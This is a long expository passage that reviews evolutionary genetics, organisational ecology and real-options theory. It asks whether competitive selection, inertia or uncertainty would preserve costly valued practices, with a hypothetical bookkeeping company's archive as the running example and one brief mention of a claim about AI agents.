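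Their estimate also implies a limit on how fast any single trait can respond to selection. The response equals the genetic covariance between the trait and relative fitness, which cannot exceed the product of their genetic standard deviations. For a trait with a heritability of 0.3, and with the estimated genetic variance in relative fitness of 0.185, the limit is √(0.3 × 0.185), or about 0.24 standard deviations per generation. Only about 5% of the rates of change measured in natural populations exceed 0.13 standard deviations per generation. Most traits therefore change much more slowly than the limit allows, perhaps because selection is spread over many traits and moves each only a little.

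Individual populations differ widely. Moiron, Charmantier and Bouwhuis (2022), in *The quantitative genetics of fitness in a wild seabird*, estimated genetic variance in lifetime fitness at practically zero among some 6,000 common terns, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a meaningful amount. By contrast, *Lifetime fitness and annual survival are heritable and highly genetically correlated* reports a heritability of 0.25 for the lifetime number of offspring of female baboons at Amboseli in Kenya. That is high enough to predict a fivefold increase in two generations, but the population has grown only modestly.

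These studies infer the cancelling from the absence of growth. Shaw, Geyer and colleagues (2026), in *Realization of ongoing evolutionary adaptation in the field*, measured it directly in three populations of partridge pea, an annual plant of the American grasslands. They planted seeds from known crosses in one year, and the next year they planted the offspring beside fresh seeds from the original crosses. Any difference between the two plantings of the original crosses had to come from the environment. At the Iowa site in 2016, each seed planted yielded 3.64 new seeds on average, and selection among families added a genetic gain of 0.48. In 2017 the same families yielded only 1.08 seeds, a drop of 2.57 that came from the worse environment. The offspring yielded even less, 0.41, probably in part because families that thrive in one year often do badly in the next.

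Selection produced a genetic gain in all six comparisons between generations, although one gain was too small to distinguish from zero and most were much smaller than Fisher's theorem predicted. Changes in the environment usually had a larger effect, often in the opposite direction. Yearly seed counts alone would therefore have shown good and bad years, but not the adaptation.

Rivals are part of the environment too, and they evolve. If an inherited improvement helps a bird take a nest site from its neighbour, the neighbour loses what the bird gains. Once the improvement has spread, every bird faces better competitors, and the average bird raises no more young than before. The fact that gains cancel out in this way would not protect anything people value. If both bookkeeping companies close their archives to outgrow each other, the archives are lost even though neither company gains market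 share.

Immigration, by contrast, can keep the trait itself from changing. Evans and colleagues used 44 years of records on great tits in two neighbouring woodland areas of the Dutch island of Vlieland. Given the heritability of clutch size, and that only females lay eggs, about 11% of the selection differential should have become genetic change each year. The observed figure was 3%. It rose to 8% when they left out newly arrived immigrants, which suggests that birds from elsewhere were diluting the local response. However, both figures are very uncertain, and neither is clearly different from zero.

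An experiment on the same island gives much better evidence that the birds could evolve. Between 1996 and 2003, researchers selected for smaller clutches in the west and larger ones in the east. Western birds started with genes for slightly larger clutches than eastern birds, and eight years of selection reversed the difference. In the 16 years before the experiment, clutch size had barely evolved in either area.

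### Traits that share genes

Many genes affect more than one trait, so selection on one trait can drag another along or hold it back. Russell Lande extended the breeder's equation to cover this in 1979. Lande's equation is

Δz̄ = Gβ

where Δz̄ lists the changes in the average of each trait, and β lists the selection gradients, which measure how strongly each trait affects relative fitness when the others stay the same. G is a table of the traits' genetic variances and of the covariances between them. With two traits, the equation becomes

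change in trait 1 = G₁₁β₁ + G₁₂β₂
change in trait 2 = G₁₂β₁ + G₂₂β₂

Suppose two traits each have a genetic variance of 0.3, and selection pushes trait 1 up with a gradient of 0.5 and trait 2 down with a gradient of −0.5. If different genes control them, the covariance G₁₂ is zero, and trait 1 rises by 0.15 per generation. If their genetic correlation is 0.9, the covariance is 0.27, and trait 1 rises by only 0.15 − 0.135 = 0.015. Both traits then change a tenth as fast, and each takes about 67 generations instead of about 7 to move by one standard deviation. If selection pushed both traits up, the same correlation would nearly double their speed, to 0.285. Pujol and colleagues report that genetic correlations in nature both help and hinder responses to selection.

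A valued trait could gain some protection in this way. If the same habits give a company a sound archive and accurate bookkeeping, competition that rewards accuracy and punishes archives will change both slowly. Somebody who redesigned the company might remove this protection by finding a way to separate the two.

Shared genes may also explain why the wings of fruit flies have kept much the same shape for tens of millions of years, even though individual flies vary considerably. In *Apparent stabilizing selection explains micro- and macroevolution of Drosophila wings*, Brändén and De Lisle (2026) had flies compete for mates in laboratory vials and analysed the wings and offspring of 1,806 of them. Flies with unusual wings had fewer offspring, and nearly all of the effect came from males. But flight hardly matters in a vial, and 29 flies with missing cross-veins in their wings did no worse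 than the rest, although 29 is too few to be conclusive. Brändén and De Lisle infer that genes for unusual wings probably do harm elsewhere in the body, and that selection against this harm preserves wing shape without acting on the wings themselves.

Genetic correlations are a less convincing explanation for stasis over such long periods, because a correlation slows the response to selection but doesn't stop it unless the correlation is perfect. Even the slow rate of 0.015 standard deviations per generation would add up to 15 standard deviations over a thousand generations.

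### Populations already near their optimum

When a population's average for a trait is close to the best value for its surroundings, selection removes individuals at both extremes and the average barely changes. Biologists call this stabilising selection, and it can be strong without causing any visible change. In *Resolving the Paradox of Stasis*, Estes and Arnold (2007) tested whether stabilising selection could explain evolution on every timescale. They used 2,639 measurements of how far a trait had moved, over intervals from one generation to ten million. The average trend was 0.84 standard deviations per million generations, nearly a million times slower than in selection experiments.

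Estes and Arnold gave six models realistic values for heritability, selection and population size, and checked which stayed within the range of the data. Random drift and an optimum that kept moving in one direction both predicted too little change over short periods and far too much over long ones. In the best model, the optimum jumps by up to about six standard deviations and then stays where it is, and the population catches up quickly. Estes and Arnold interpret this as an optimum that moves within fixed limits, because a way of life such as catching insects in flight is possible only with certain kinds of body. Low heritability could not produce the same pattern, since even a barely heritable trait can evolve a long way in 10,000 generations.

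Data on living populations fit this picture. In 197 cases where Estes and Arnold could estimate the optimum, 46% of the population averages were within one standard deviation of it and 65% were within two. Their test of the models was lenient, though, because the data cover a wide range and a single jump in the optimum represents what must often have been several. Biologists may also stop counting a lineage as the same one once it has changed a lot, which would make the record look more stable than evolution was.

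A population that stays the same may therefore be unable to change, may be changing while something else offsets the result, or may already be near its optimum. The great tit experiment, the partridge peas and the research on fitness in wild animals all weaken the idea that populations generally lack the capacity to evolve. Estes and Arnold's results make a lack of capacity an unlikely explanation for long-term stasis. Still, as the terns suggest, some populations may lack that capacity, and others may be stuck because any small change to their present form makes them less fit.

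Limited variation seems to matter more for how long fast change can last. Pagel and colleagues simulated about 120,000 populations of 1,000 individuals, each with an optimum that kept moving in one direction. Only 5% survived for 240,000 generations. The survivors typically changed by about 3% of a standard deviation per generation, compared with roughly 20% in the fruit fly experiments. They also had about twice as much new variation from mutation as the populations that died out.

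Which of these explanations is right matters a great deal for the claim about AI agents. A population that can't change is evidence against the premise that adjustment is fast. But a population near its optimum has already adjusted, as the claim implies it would, so its stability doesn't show that adaptation is slow. Many of the best-known examples of stasis may be populations near their optimum. If so, they give little reason to hope that valued traits will last because evolution is slow.

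### Why antibiotic resistance evolves so quickly

Bacteria can become resistant to an antibiotic within days. Suppose an infection contains ten billion bacteria, and one in a hundred million carries a mutation that makes it resistant. About a hundred resistant cells are then present before the first dose. If the drug halves the number of ordinary cells every hour while resistant cells double, the log odds of resistance rise by 2 × ln 2, or about 1.39, per hour. Going from one in a hundred million to 99% of the population requires a rise of about 23, which takes about 17 hours. In real infections, the immune system and uneven doses make resistance spread more slowly and less predictably, but doctors met the problem almost as soon as they had antibiotics. In the British Medical Research Council's 1948 trial of streptomycin against tuberculosis, many patients carried resistant bacteria within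 a few months.

Bacteria adapt this quickly for several reasons. The population is so large that a useful mutation probably exists already or will soon appear. The drug is present for the whole treatment and affects survival more than anything else in the bacterium's surroundings, so selection keeps favouring resistance. A single mutation can let a bacterium multiply where it would otherwise die, so resistance doesn't have to build up through small changes in hundreds of genes. Bacteria can also get resistance genes from one another, so they don't always need a new mutation.

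Doctors can slow the evolution of resistance by giving a patient two drugs at once, so that bacteria need two rare mutations instead of one. If resistance to each drug requires its own mutation, only about one cell in 10^16 will have both. An infection of ten billion bacteria then has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of containing a doubly resistant cell when treatment starts. Tuberculosis trials soon after 1948 found that adding a second drug made resistance to streptomycin much rarer, even though the bacteria were as numerous and reproduced as quickly as before.

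Larger organisms can also adapt quickly when one pressure dominates. Shaw and colleagues list cases that took between 5 and 20 generations, including plants that evolved resistance to herbicides or tolerance of metals in the soil. Adaptation through very few genes is less predictable, however, because it depends heavily on whether the right variant is present. In simulations, *Polygenic and monogenic adaptation drive evolutionary rescue* found that genetic variance in fitness differed more between runs when few genes controlled a trait than when many did.

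Closing the sound archive resembles a resistance mutation in that a company can do it immediately, in a single step. But the advantage it gives is small compared with the other things that determine which company grows. Fast copying would shorten each generation but wouldn't increase that advantage. If a rival drove any company that kept an archive out of business within a year, conditions would be much closer to those in an infection.

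## Structural inertia: why selection can favour organisations that resist change

Unlike a bacterium, which cannot decide to become resistant to a drug, a company can choose to copy a rival, replace its managers or close a department. If most companies made such changes quickly and well, a whole industry could adapt within a few years, before selection had noticeably changed any company's market share. The slow pace of selection would then matter much less.

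In the 1970s, most researchers explained organisations by adaptation of this kind. The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued in *The Population Ecology of Organizations* (1977) that organisations face such strong pressure against changing their structure that researchers also need models of competition and selection. Their essay gave rise to the field of organisational ecology. According to Singh and Lumsden's *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology* (1990), the field's main principle is that existing organisations resist change, so a population changes mostly because new organisations open and old ones close.

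Testing this requires tracking individual organisations, not just counting them. If half the bookkeeping firms in a country use paper ledgers and twenty years later none do, the paper firms may have bought computers, or they may have closed while computerised firms opened. Organisational ecologists therefore use directories and official filings to record when each organisation opened, what it changed and when it closed. They then estimate the hazard of failure, which is the risk that an organisation still in business will fail in the next short period, and examine how it varies with age, size and earlier changes.

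How long a costly value can last also depends on whether owners adapt. If they do, they could close every sound archive in the same year. Selection alone could take more than a thousand years to remove the archives.

### How reliability leads to resistance

Hannan and Freeman's first essay started from the observation that organisations resist change. In 1984 they argued that selection produces this resistance. Kelly and Amburgey (1991), in *Organizational Inertia and Momentum*, explain the argument step by step before testing it.

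Customers, investors and employees may care more about reliability than about efficiency. Eastern Air Lines guaranteed a seat to every passenger on its shuttle service and kept spare aircraft ready to honour the promise. On 12 June 1961 it flew an extra aircraft for one passenger because the scheduled flight was full, and the publicity more than made up for the loss. People also want accountability, meaning that an organisation can show how it used its resources and which rules it followed. For a hospital, proving that licensed doctors gave accepted treatments may matter even more than having every patient recover completely.

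To be reliable and accountable, an organisation has to reproduce its structure faithfully even as employees come and go. Fixed roles, written rules and standard routines make this possible, but they also make the organisation hard to change, and people whose jobs or status depend on them will defend them. If reliable organisations survive more often, and reliability also makes them resist change, then resistance becomes more common as less reliable organisations fail. Resistance can spread this way even if it does not itself help organisations survive, just as selection for one trait can change another trait influenced by the same genes.

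Hannan and Freeman applied the argument mainly to the four core features they listed: an organisation's stated goals, forms of authority, basic technology, and marketing strategy, including the kinds of customers it serves. Peripheral features protect the core or connect it to the outside world, for example through joint ventures or directors who sit on several boards. Organisations should be able to change these fairly often without much danger, whereas Hannan and Freeman called core changes "rare and costly". Closing the bookkeeping company's sound archive would be a core change if the founders wrote the archive into the company's stated goals. If the archive is only a line in the budget, the company could probably drop it with little disruption.

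In this theory, an organisation has high inertia if it reorganises its core much more slowly than its environment changes. A company that takes three years to replace its basic technology is flexible if its environment changes every thirty years, and inert if it changes every year. The lag formula, v/r, makes the same comparison.

When conditions keep reversing, changing to match them can be worse than not changing at all. Imagine that conditions alternate every two years and that a company takes two years to reorganise. If it starts at each reversal, it finishes just as conditions reverse again, so it is always suited to the conditions that have just ended. A company that never changes is suited to its conditions half the time. Singh and Lumsden describe a related prediction about specialists, which depend on a narrow range of conditions. Where fluctuations are frequent and brief, specialists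 should fail less often than generalists because they can outlast the bad periods. The little evidence available in 1990, including a 1983 study of restaurants by Freeman and Hannan, agreed with this.

### When an improvement raises the risk of failure

New organisations tend to fail more often than old ones. In 1965 the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe attributed this to a "liability of newness": their staff are still learning their roles and how to work together, and they have to win customers from rivals those customers already know. Singh and Lumsden judge that most of the evidence supports the pattern, but part of it may arise because weaker organisations fail sooner. If half of a group of new firms have a yearly failure risk of 20% and the other half have a risk of 2%, the average risk falls from 11% in the first year to about 4% ten years later, even though no firm has become safer,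 because most of the high-risk firms have failed.

Hannan and Freeman argue that changing a core feature makes an organisation partly new again. Employees have to learn new roles, old routines stop working, and customers no longer know what to expect. The organisation loses the reliability it had built up, and its risk of failure rises back towards that of a newcomer.

In this invented example, an organisation with a 2% risk of failing each year replaces its basic technology with a better one. Its risk jumps to 12% in the first year, falls by two percentage points a year, and settles at 1%. The table compares it with an organisation that changes nothing. Accumulated risk is the sum of the yearly risks so far and is not a probability.

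| Years since the change | Accumulated risk without the change (points) | Accumulated risk with the change (points) | Survivors per 100 without the change | Survivors per 100 with the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 | 98 | 88 |
| 6 | 12 | 42 | 89 | 64 |
| 20 | 40 | 56 | 67 | 56 |
| 36 | 72 | 72 | 48 | 48 |

The two accumulated risks become equal only after 36 years. Over the first two decades, organisations that had adopted the better technology would fail more often, so selection would favour those that kept the worse one.

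The break-even point depends heavily on how fast the organisation recovers. If its risk fell by four points a year instead of two, it would be better off for having changed after 21 years. The risk of not changing matters even more. If conditions have shifted so that keeping the old technology would mean a risk of 6% a year, the changed organisation is already ahead in the eighth year. Many organisations in a calm environment could therefore be right not to improve, even though the same reluctance would destroy them in a turbulent one.

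### Cascades of change and poor foresight

The 1984 argument did not explain why changing one part of an organisation should disturb the rest so badly. Hannan, Pólos and Carroll offer an explanation in *Cascading Organizational Change* (2003). They describe an organisation as a set of units, some of which set rules for others, and call the formal rules about work, authority and resources its architecture. When one unit changes a rule, the existing arrangements of the units below it may break the new rule. Those units then adjust, which can cause conflicts further down. At General Motors in 1920, Alfred Sloan's plan for semi-independent divisions led to further changes in product policy, coordination and finance. Sloan later wrote that nobody could have deduced the final arrangements from the plan.

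The size of the cascade depends on what Hannan and colleagues call intricacy, meaning how closely the units rely on one another. If each unit that changes in one organisation forces an average of half a further unit to change, one initial change leads to two changed units in total (1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2). In a second organisation, where the average is 0.9, the total is ten. Viscosity is the time a typical unit takes to adjust. If it is three months in both, the first organisation spends six unit-months reorganising and the second spends thirty.

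While a unit reorganises, it misses opportunities such as new contracts, so the organisation's resources shrink and its risk of failure rises. From these assumptions, Hannan and colleagues prove that a change in architecture does more harm, on average, the more intricate and viscous the organisation is. *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change Revisited I*, an earlier paper by the same three researchers, adds that the chance of failure keeps rising for as long as the reorganisation lasts. In the worked example, risk starts to fall after the first year, but each extra year the organisation spent at 12% would delay the break-even point by 11 years.

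*Cascading Organizational Change* also drops the list of four core features, a restriction that it says "now seems unfounded". Researchers testing the theory had already treated a very wide variety of features as core. In the newer version, a change is serious to the extent that it sets off other changes. This definition is better but harder to apply, because an outsider has to know which units depend on which. Under this definition, closing the archive would be easy if no other unit relied on it, however prominently it appeared in the company's goals.

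The argument that selection favours resistance to change also depends on poor foresight, because a well-run organisation that foresaw the full cost of a change would avoid it if it cost more than it brought in. Suppose a change would bring in 10 million and cause 15 million in disruption, but managers expect only 5 million of disruption because they don't know how many units it will affect. A flexible company makes the change and loses 5 million, while a company too rigid to make it loses nothing. If the managers of both companies had foreseen the full cost, neither would have tried the change. Rigidity would then have been no advantage, and it would have been a handicap whenever a change was worth making.

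Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll (2004), in *The evolution of inertia*, develop this reasoning into theorems about populations. In a closed population, which no new organisations enter, median inertia rises over time. Selection for inertia is stronger when organisations are more intricate and when their structure is more opaque, so that people inside cannot see how the units affect each other. Both conditions make it harder to foresee how damaging a change will be. Selection for inertia is weaker where cultural asperity is greater, meaning that an organisation's cultural norms restrict its structure more tightly.

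The theorems depend on certain assumptions, including that organisations miss opportunities when they reorganise and that no new organisations enter the population. In most industries new organisations keep entering, and if they are more flexible than the survivors, the typical level of inertia may never rise. The theorems are most useful for identifying what the advantage of inertia depends on. Inertia protects organisations whose managers would otherwise make harmful mistakes, so better foresight should reduce the advantage even if reorganising stays as disruptive as before.

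### Tests of whether change is dangerous

Kelly and Amburgey ran their test on 136 American airlines, which they followed from 1962 to 1985. From 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Board, a federal agency, controlled which airlines could enter or leave the industry and what they charged. Congress removed these controls on 24 October 1978. Kelly and Amburgey recorded four kinds of core change: widening the range of products (passengers, mail, parcels and freight), narrowing it, moving into other businesses, and leaving them. They expected these changes to become more common after deregulation and to raise the risk of failure.

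Neither prediction held. After 1978, airlines became less likely to move into or out of other businesses, and they changed their range of products no more often than before. None of the four kinds of change had a statistically significant effect on the risk of failure, whether or not Kelly and Amburgey counted airlines that disappeared through takeovers. They concluded that the theory needed substantial modification.

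The first result is less damaging than it looks. If an industry's environment changes dramatically and most organisations carry on as before, they have high inertia by the 1984 definition. Airlines also made changes that the study did not count, such as adopting hub-and-spoke routes, frequent-flyer schemes, complicated fares and lower pay scales for new employees. The list of core features does not make clear whether these count as core changes.

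The absence of an effect on failure is a more direct challenge, but it rests on few events. Kelly and Amburgey observed 89 changes of all four kinds and 62 failures, and their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect. They also counted how many changes each airline had ever made, but did not account for how recent those changes were. In the worked example, the changed organisation has a very high risk for a few years and a lower one for decades afterwards, so comparing average yearly risk over 36 years would show no difference.

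Studies of other organisations gave mixed results. Jitendra Singh, Robert House and David Tucker (1986) found that voluntary organisations in Toronto were more likely to fail if they changed their service area or sponsor, but not if they changed their goals or structure. Replacing the chief executive, a peripheral change, went with a lower risk. Heather Haveman studied Californian savings and loan associations, which took deposits and lent mainly for homes. An early version of her study, from 1990, found that three kinds of core change raised the risk of failure and five had no clear effect. Across the airlines, voluntary organisations and savings and loan associations, five of the sixteen kinds of core change were harmful.

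When Haveman published the research in 1992, she argued more specifically that change can improve performance and survival when the environment has been transformed, as the associations' had been, and when the new activity builds on skills the organisation already has. High interest rates and new regulations had undermined the associations' traditional business, so standing still was dangerous. Their situation resembles the version of the worked example in which keeping the old technology means a risk of 6% a year.

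*Resetting the Clock* (Amburgey, Kelly and Barnett, 1993) addressed the problem of timing by allowing the effect of a change to vary with the time since it happened. It used the histories of 1,011 Finnish newspapers over 193 years, a much larger sample than the airline study's. The risk of failure rose immediately after a change and then declined, as Hannan and Freeman had predicted. The size of the effect also depended on the newspaper's age when it made the change. Two of the three researchers had carried out the airline study, so this result did not come from supporters of the theory hoping to confirm it.

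In a 1995 review, William Barnett and Glenn Carroll explained why earlier results had conflicted. Change has a process effect, which comes from the disruption of moving to a new arrangement, and a content effect, which comes from how the new arrangement differs from the old one. In the worked example, the jump to 12% is a process effect and the eventual fall from 2% to 1% is a content effect. Process effects should nearly always be harmful at first. Content effects may be good or bad, depending on the skill and luck of those who chose the change. A study that measures only the sum of the two effects can therefore find harm, benefit or no net effect.

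The distinction makes sense of the evidence but makes the theory harder to refute, because some combination of the two effects will fit almost any total effect. Timing provides a better test, since disruption should fade while the benefits or drawbacks of the new arrangement remain. The Finnish newspapers fit this pattern, but it could appear even if change did no harm. Newspapers that are losing readers probably change more often than healthy ones, and many of them would have closed anyway, so the risk would be high just after a change and lower among those still publishing years later. Ruling this out would take an experiment that assigned changes at random, which is possible for some management practices but hardly for a newspaper's whole identity.

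### Repeating old changes

In both the airline and newspaper studies, organisations that had made one kind of change were more likely to make the same kind again, a pattern Hannan and Freeman had not included in their theory. The airlines were also generally less likely to make a different kind of change. Among the newspapers, the chance of repeating a change rose immediately and then declined. Kelly and Amburgey call this tendency to repeat changes momentum, and suggest that an organisation is inert when it continues past trends after its environment has changed.

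Some of this momentum may only reflect lasting differences between organisations. An airline run by people who like buying other companies will buy several, even if the first purchase does not cause the second. Such differences are less able to explain why momentum declined over time among the newspapers, because a permanent liking for change would not decline.

If momentum is real, inertia does not reliably protect valued practices. A company that has never cut an activity its owners care about may find the first cut very difficult. Once it has closed one, it has managers and procedures for closing others, and the same tendency to keep doing what it has done before would make it more likely to close the archive too.

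### Whether organisations slow down with age

According to the theory, older organisations should change their core less readily, because they have had longer to settle into routines. In Kelly and Amburgey's study, older airlines were less likely than young ones to narrow their range of products or to move into other businesses. But two Toronto studies, one of 389 voluntary organisations between 1970 and 1982 and the other of 756 day-care centres between 1971 and 1989, found that older organisations were more likely to make core changes. Kelly and Amburgey point out that both studies covered fairly new kinds of organisation, so even the oldest may not have been old enough to show the effect.

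Even if organisations clearly changed less as they aged, this could have several causes. Individual organisations may become more rigid as they add rules, staff and outside commitments. Or flexible organisations may fail sooner, so that the survivors are mostly rigid even though none of them has become more so. Only the second process is selection, but the 1984 theory relies on both.

*Age-Related Structural Inertia* (Le Mens, Hannan and Pólos, 2014) adds another cause of inertia by assuming that people resist changing arrangements they have lived with for a long time. When an organisation opens, all its members and arrangements are new. If a fifth of the staff leave at random each year, average time in the organisation rises from zero towards four years, so members become more attached to the way things are. This slows change, which gives them longer to get used to each arrangement and so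 slows change further. In the model, an organisation that changes less than it could for even one year is permanently slower to change than it would otherwise have been.

Staff turnover limits how long people have to become attached to anything, so an organisation's speed of change may fall but settle at a level above zero. If that speed is still faster than customers' tastes drift, the organisation need never become obsolete. High turnover makes this more likely, but new arrivals bring less experience.

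Le Mens and colleagues measured the speed of change using the patents of 61 American biotechnology firms from 1987 to 1994. They described each patent by the technical categories of the earlier patents it cited, and calculated how far each firm's collection of patents moved in a year. When they compared each firm with itself at earlier ages, they estimated that speed fell by about 8 points on this scale in the first ten years. The estimated fall was about 2.6 points when they compared firms of different ages within the same year. The second estimate is safer because a firm's age and the calendar year rise together, so the first may include changes that affected all biotechnology firms.

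Part of the decline may also come from how speed is calculated. Patents a firm already owns count as having moved no distance, so they pull down the average as they accumulate. A firm that adds two patents in a year, each 5 points from its nearest predecessor, has a speed of 2.5 if it started the year with two patents. If it started with twenty, the same two additions give a speed of about 0.45. Le Mens and colleagues adjust for the number of patents and report that other measures of speed give the same main result, which reduces the problem but may not remove it.

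An earlier study of biotechnology and semiconductor firms, by Jesper Sørensen and Toby Stuart (2000), suggests that an old firm can be very productive and still find it hard to go in a new direction. Older firms obtained patents at a higher rate than younger ones, but their patents stayed closer to the firms' own previous work, drew on older technology and had less influence on later inventions.

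### How much of the theory survives

In 2003 Hannan and colleagues wrote that the research "generally supports the basic insights" of the theory. Their assessment is fair for the idea that reorganising is disruptive and temporarily raises the risk of failure. The newspaper study is the best evidence for this idea, though newspapers already in trouble may account for part of the effect. Their assessment is too generous for the broader prediction that core changes make organisations more likely to fail, since most of the changes in the airline, Toronto and Californian studies had no clear effect on survival. The effect of age probably differs between industries, and the fixed list of core features has not held up.

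The theory's most interesting claim, that selection makes populations more resistant to change, has the least direct support. It follows from the theorems if reorganising is disruptive and foresight is poor. But none of these studies followed a population over time to measure whether rigid organisations became more common because flexible ones failed. The known results are consistent with selection for inertia, but also with organisations becoming more rigid over time for reasons unrelated to selection.

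Even in its weaker form, the theory gives a reason to doubt that competition quickly brings organisations to the best available structure. Because of process effects, an organisation may know exactly which structure would serve it best and still be wise not to adopt it, if it would probably fail during the change. Competition also increases this risk in one respect, because an organisation with strong rivals and no slack has fewer resources to draw on while it reorganises.

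This barrier applies to organisations that already exist. A new bookkeeping company that opens without a sound archive has nothing to reorganise and no employees attached to the old arrangement, though it faces the ordinary risks of being new. Inertia among established companies can therefore delay the loss of archives only as long as newcomers find it hard to enter. The US government had kept new airlines out of the industry for forty years before deregulation. Kelly and Amburgey expected existing airlines to make core changes once it ended these restrictions. They found that most did not, but the number of new airlines rose dramatically.

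## Uncertainty: when waiting is better than changing

Uncertainty here means not knowing whether a change will be worthwhile and being able to find out only by waiting. If a company could pay for a trial that gave the answer immediately, its problem would be a verification cost instead. An airline might have hesitated in 1978 even if it could have reorganised overnight without disruption, because nobody knew which routes would be profitable once the controls had gone. An airline that bought aircraft for the wrong routes could probably sell them only at a loss.

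Suppose the bookkeeping company can buy machines that read paper invoices. They cost 100 and last forever. They will save either 15 or 5 a year, with equal odds, depending on how much paper the company's new customers send. The company will only learn which after a year. It discounts future money at 10% a year and counts each year's saving at the start of the year.

If the company buys now, the machines save 10 a year on average. That is worth 10 + 10/0.1 = 110, so the company gains 10. If it waits, it buys only after good news, when the machines are worth 15 + 15/0.1 = 165 and the gain is 65. A 50% chance of gaining 65 in a year is worth ½ × 65/1.1 ≈ 29.5 today. Buying now is profitable, but waiting is worth almost three times as much.

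Waiting a year costs the company little, because it gives up an average saving of 10 but gains 9.1 from keeping its 100 for that year. Waiting also avoids a 50% chance of losing 45, which is worth 20.5. The advantage of waiting depends on the purchase being hard to undo. If the seller would take the machines back at full price after a year, buying at once would be worth 30.5, and the company would have no reason to wait.

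Dixit and Pindyck (1994) gave the first detailed account of investment along these lines. A firm that could make an irreversible change but hasn't yet holds something like a financial option, which is a right to buy without an obligation to. Making the change means "killing" the option, in Pindyck's word, because the firm can no longer wait for news before deciding. The value of keeping that choice open is called the option value of waiting, and a change has to earn enough to make up for losing it.

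### The band of inaction

The same reasoning applies in reverse to selling the machines. Suppose a company that already has them can sell them for 50. Let m be the average yearly saving a company expects from the machines, with the true figure either 5 higher or 5 lower. For a company without machines, buying now is worth 11m − 100, and waiting a year is worth ½ × (11(m + 5) − 100)/1.1. The two choices are worth the same when m is about 13.3. A company with machines can sell now for 50, or keep them for a year and sell only if the saving turns out to be the lower figure, which is worth m + ½ × (11(m + 5) + 50)/1.1. These choices are worth the same when m is about 0.4. Repeating the calculation with less uncertainty gives the other rows of the table.

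| Uncertainty about the yearly saving | Buy at once only if the average saving is above | Sell at once only if the average saving is below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1 | 4.5 |
| 2 either way | 10.8 | 2.9 |
| 5 either way | 13.3 | 0.4 |

The range between the two limits is a band of inaction, where a company does best to stay as it is for now. A band would exist even without uncertainty, because the machines lose half their price as soon as a company buys them. Uncertainty makes the band almost three times as wide.

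Two companies with identical prospects can therefore behave differently and both be right. If the machines would save 8 a year on average, a company that already has them should keep them, but one without them should not buy them. An observer might conclude that one company was failing to adapt, when they differ only in what they did years ago. This could explain some of the productivity gaps between factories, though the figures don't show how much.

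The archive gains some protection in the same way. A company that breaks up its collection of old recordings may never be able to reassemble it, so if there is a fair chance that customers will come to care about the collection, closing the archive has to save a good deal more than the closure appears to cost. But a company without an archive has just as much reason to put off starting one, so uncertainty favours existing practices over new ones, whether or not anybody values them.

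In the example all the uncertainty disappears after a year. Usually a project's value keeps moving, and a firm that waits gets better information but never complete information. Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2008), in *Preemption Games*, give the standard rule for this case, which is to invest once the project's value reaches 1 + w times its cost. If the value has no upward or downward trend,

w = 1/(β − 1), where β = ½ + √(¼ + 2ρ/σ²)

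Here ρ is the discount rate and σ is the volatility, roughly the typical size of a year's percentage change in the project's value. With a discount rate of 10%, a firm should wait until the project is worth 1.25 times its cost at 10% volatility, 1.56 times at 20%, and 2.38 times at 40%. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, found that for reasonable parameter values it is best to wait until the benefits are twice the cost. A firm that followed the textbook rule, which is to make any change whose value exceeds its cost, would act much too soon.

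### Whether firms respond less when they are uncertain

A large firm has many plants and several kinds of equipment, each with its own band of inaction, and in most years at least one of them crosses a limit. This is why annual company accounts hardly ever show a year with no investment, even though the theory predicts periods of inaction. Bloom, Bond and Van Reenen (2006), in *Uncertainty and Investment Dynamics*, simulated firms of 250 production units each to see what would still be visible in the firm's total investment. They found that firms should respond less to a change in demand when they are uncertain, and that large changes should produce a more than proportionate response because they push more units over the limit.

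They then looked for both patterns in 672 British manufacturing companies between 1972 and 1991. They measured a company's uncertainty by how much its share price moved from day to day within the year. When sales rose, a company at the upper quartile of uncertainty raised its investment in the first year by about half as much as one at the lower quartile. A company at the 90th percentile raised it by a quarter as much as one at the 10th. The simulated firms showed similarly large differences. The response also grew more than proportionally with the rise in sales, so waiting should hold back small improvements more than large ones.

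Bloom and colleagues could not establish whether uncertainty changes how much capital firms have in the long run. They estimate that firms catch up with demand, but so slowly that a difference remains after ten years. An earlier study of Italian firms, by Luigi Guiso and Giuseppe Parigi, measured uncertainty from managers' demand forecasts and found a similar result, which makes it less likely that the British finding comes from a peculiarity of share prices.

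Apart from the option value of waiting, firms in volatile markets may also respond less because they pay less attention to one year's sales, since a good year there is a poor guide to the next. The option-value theory also predicts a stronger effect for firms with more market power, but Bloom and colleagues found no sign of this, although their measures of market power were rough. The prediction that uncertain firms respond less to demand holds when firms lose money on resale. When the only cost is a fixed one, such as closing a factory for a refit, uncertain firms invest less often but do more each time, and in the simulation they responded more strongly to demand.

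### The fear of being overtaken

The bookkeeping company has been deciding as if it had no rivals. Suppose only one set of machines is for sale and another company may buy it during the year. Waiting is then worth 29.5 times the chance that the machines are still for sale, and buying at once is better if the chance of losing them is above about two in three.

Competition can erode the value of waiting, however, because rivals make the same calculation. If two identical companies both plan to invest when a project is worth 150, either can take it by investing at 149. The other can respond by planning to invest at 148, and so on until the project is worth barely more than it costs. Steven Grenadier made roughly this argument in 2002. In his model, firms commit to a plan and do not react if a rival departs from it. Back and Paulsen (2009), in *Open-Loop Equilibria and Perfect Competition in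 Option Exercise Games*, showed that when firms can react, there is an equilibrium in which the option to delay is worth nothing.

Anderson and colleagues observed this in a laboratory. Each of their 72 subjects had a private cost of investing between 50 and 80 and watched the value of an investment rise and fall on a screen, knowing that it could vanish at any moment. Subjects who had an opportunity to themselves typically invested when it was worth about 80 or 87, depending on how the value moved. Subjects in groups of three, where the first to invest took everything, typically invested at 66 or 67. Competition removed much of the delay, but not all of it.

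According to the theory behind the experiment, some delay remained because an agent can wait longer when it has a larger lead over its next-best rival. A person with a cost of 50 knows that two rivals with random costs between 50 and 80 will probably need a higher value before they can profit, so that person can wait until the value is close to 60. Someone with a cost of 80 has no such margin and should invest as soon as the value exceeds the cost. In the experiment, the person with the lowest cost got the investment about 80% of the time.

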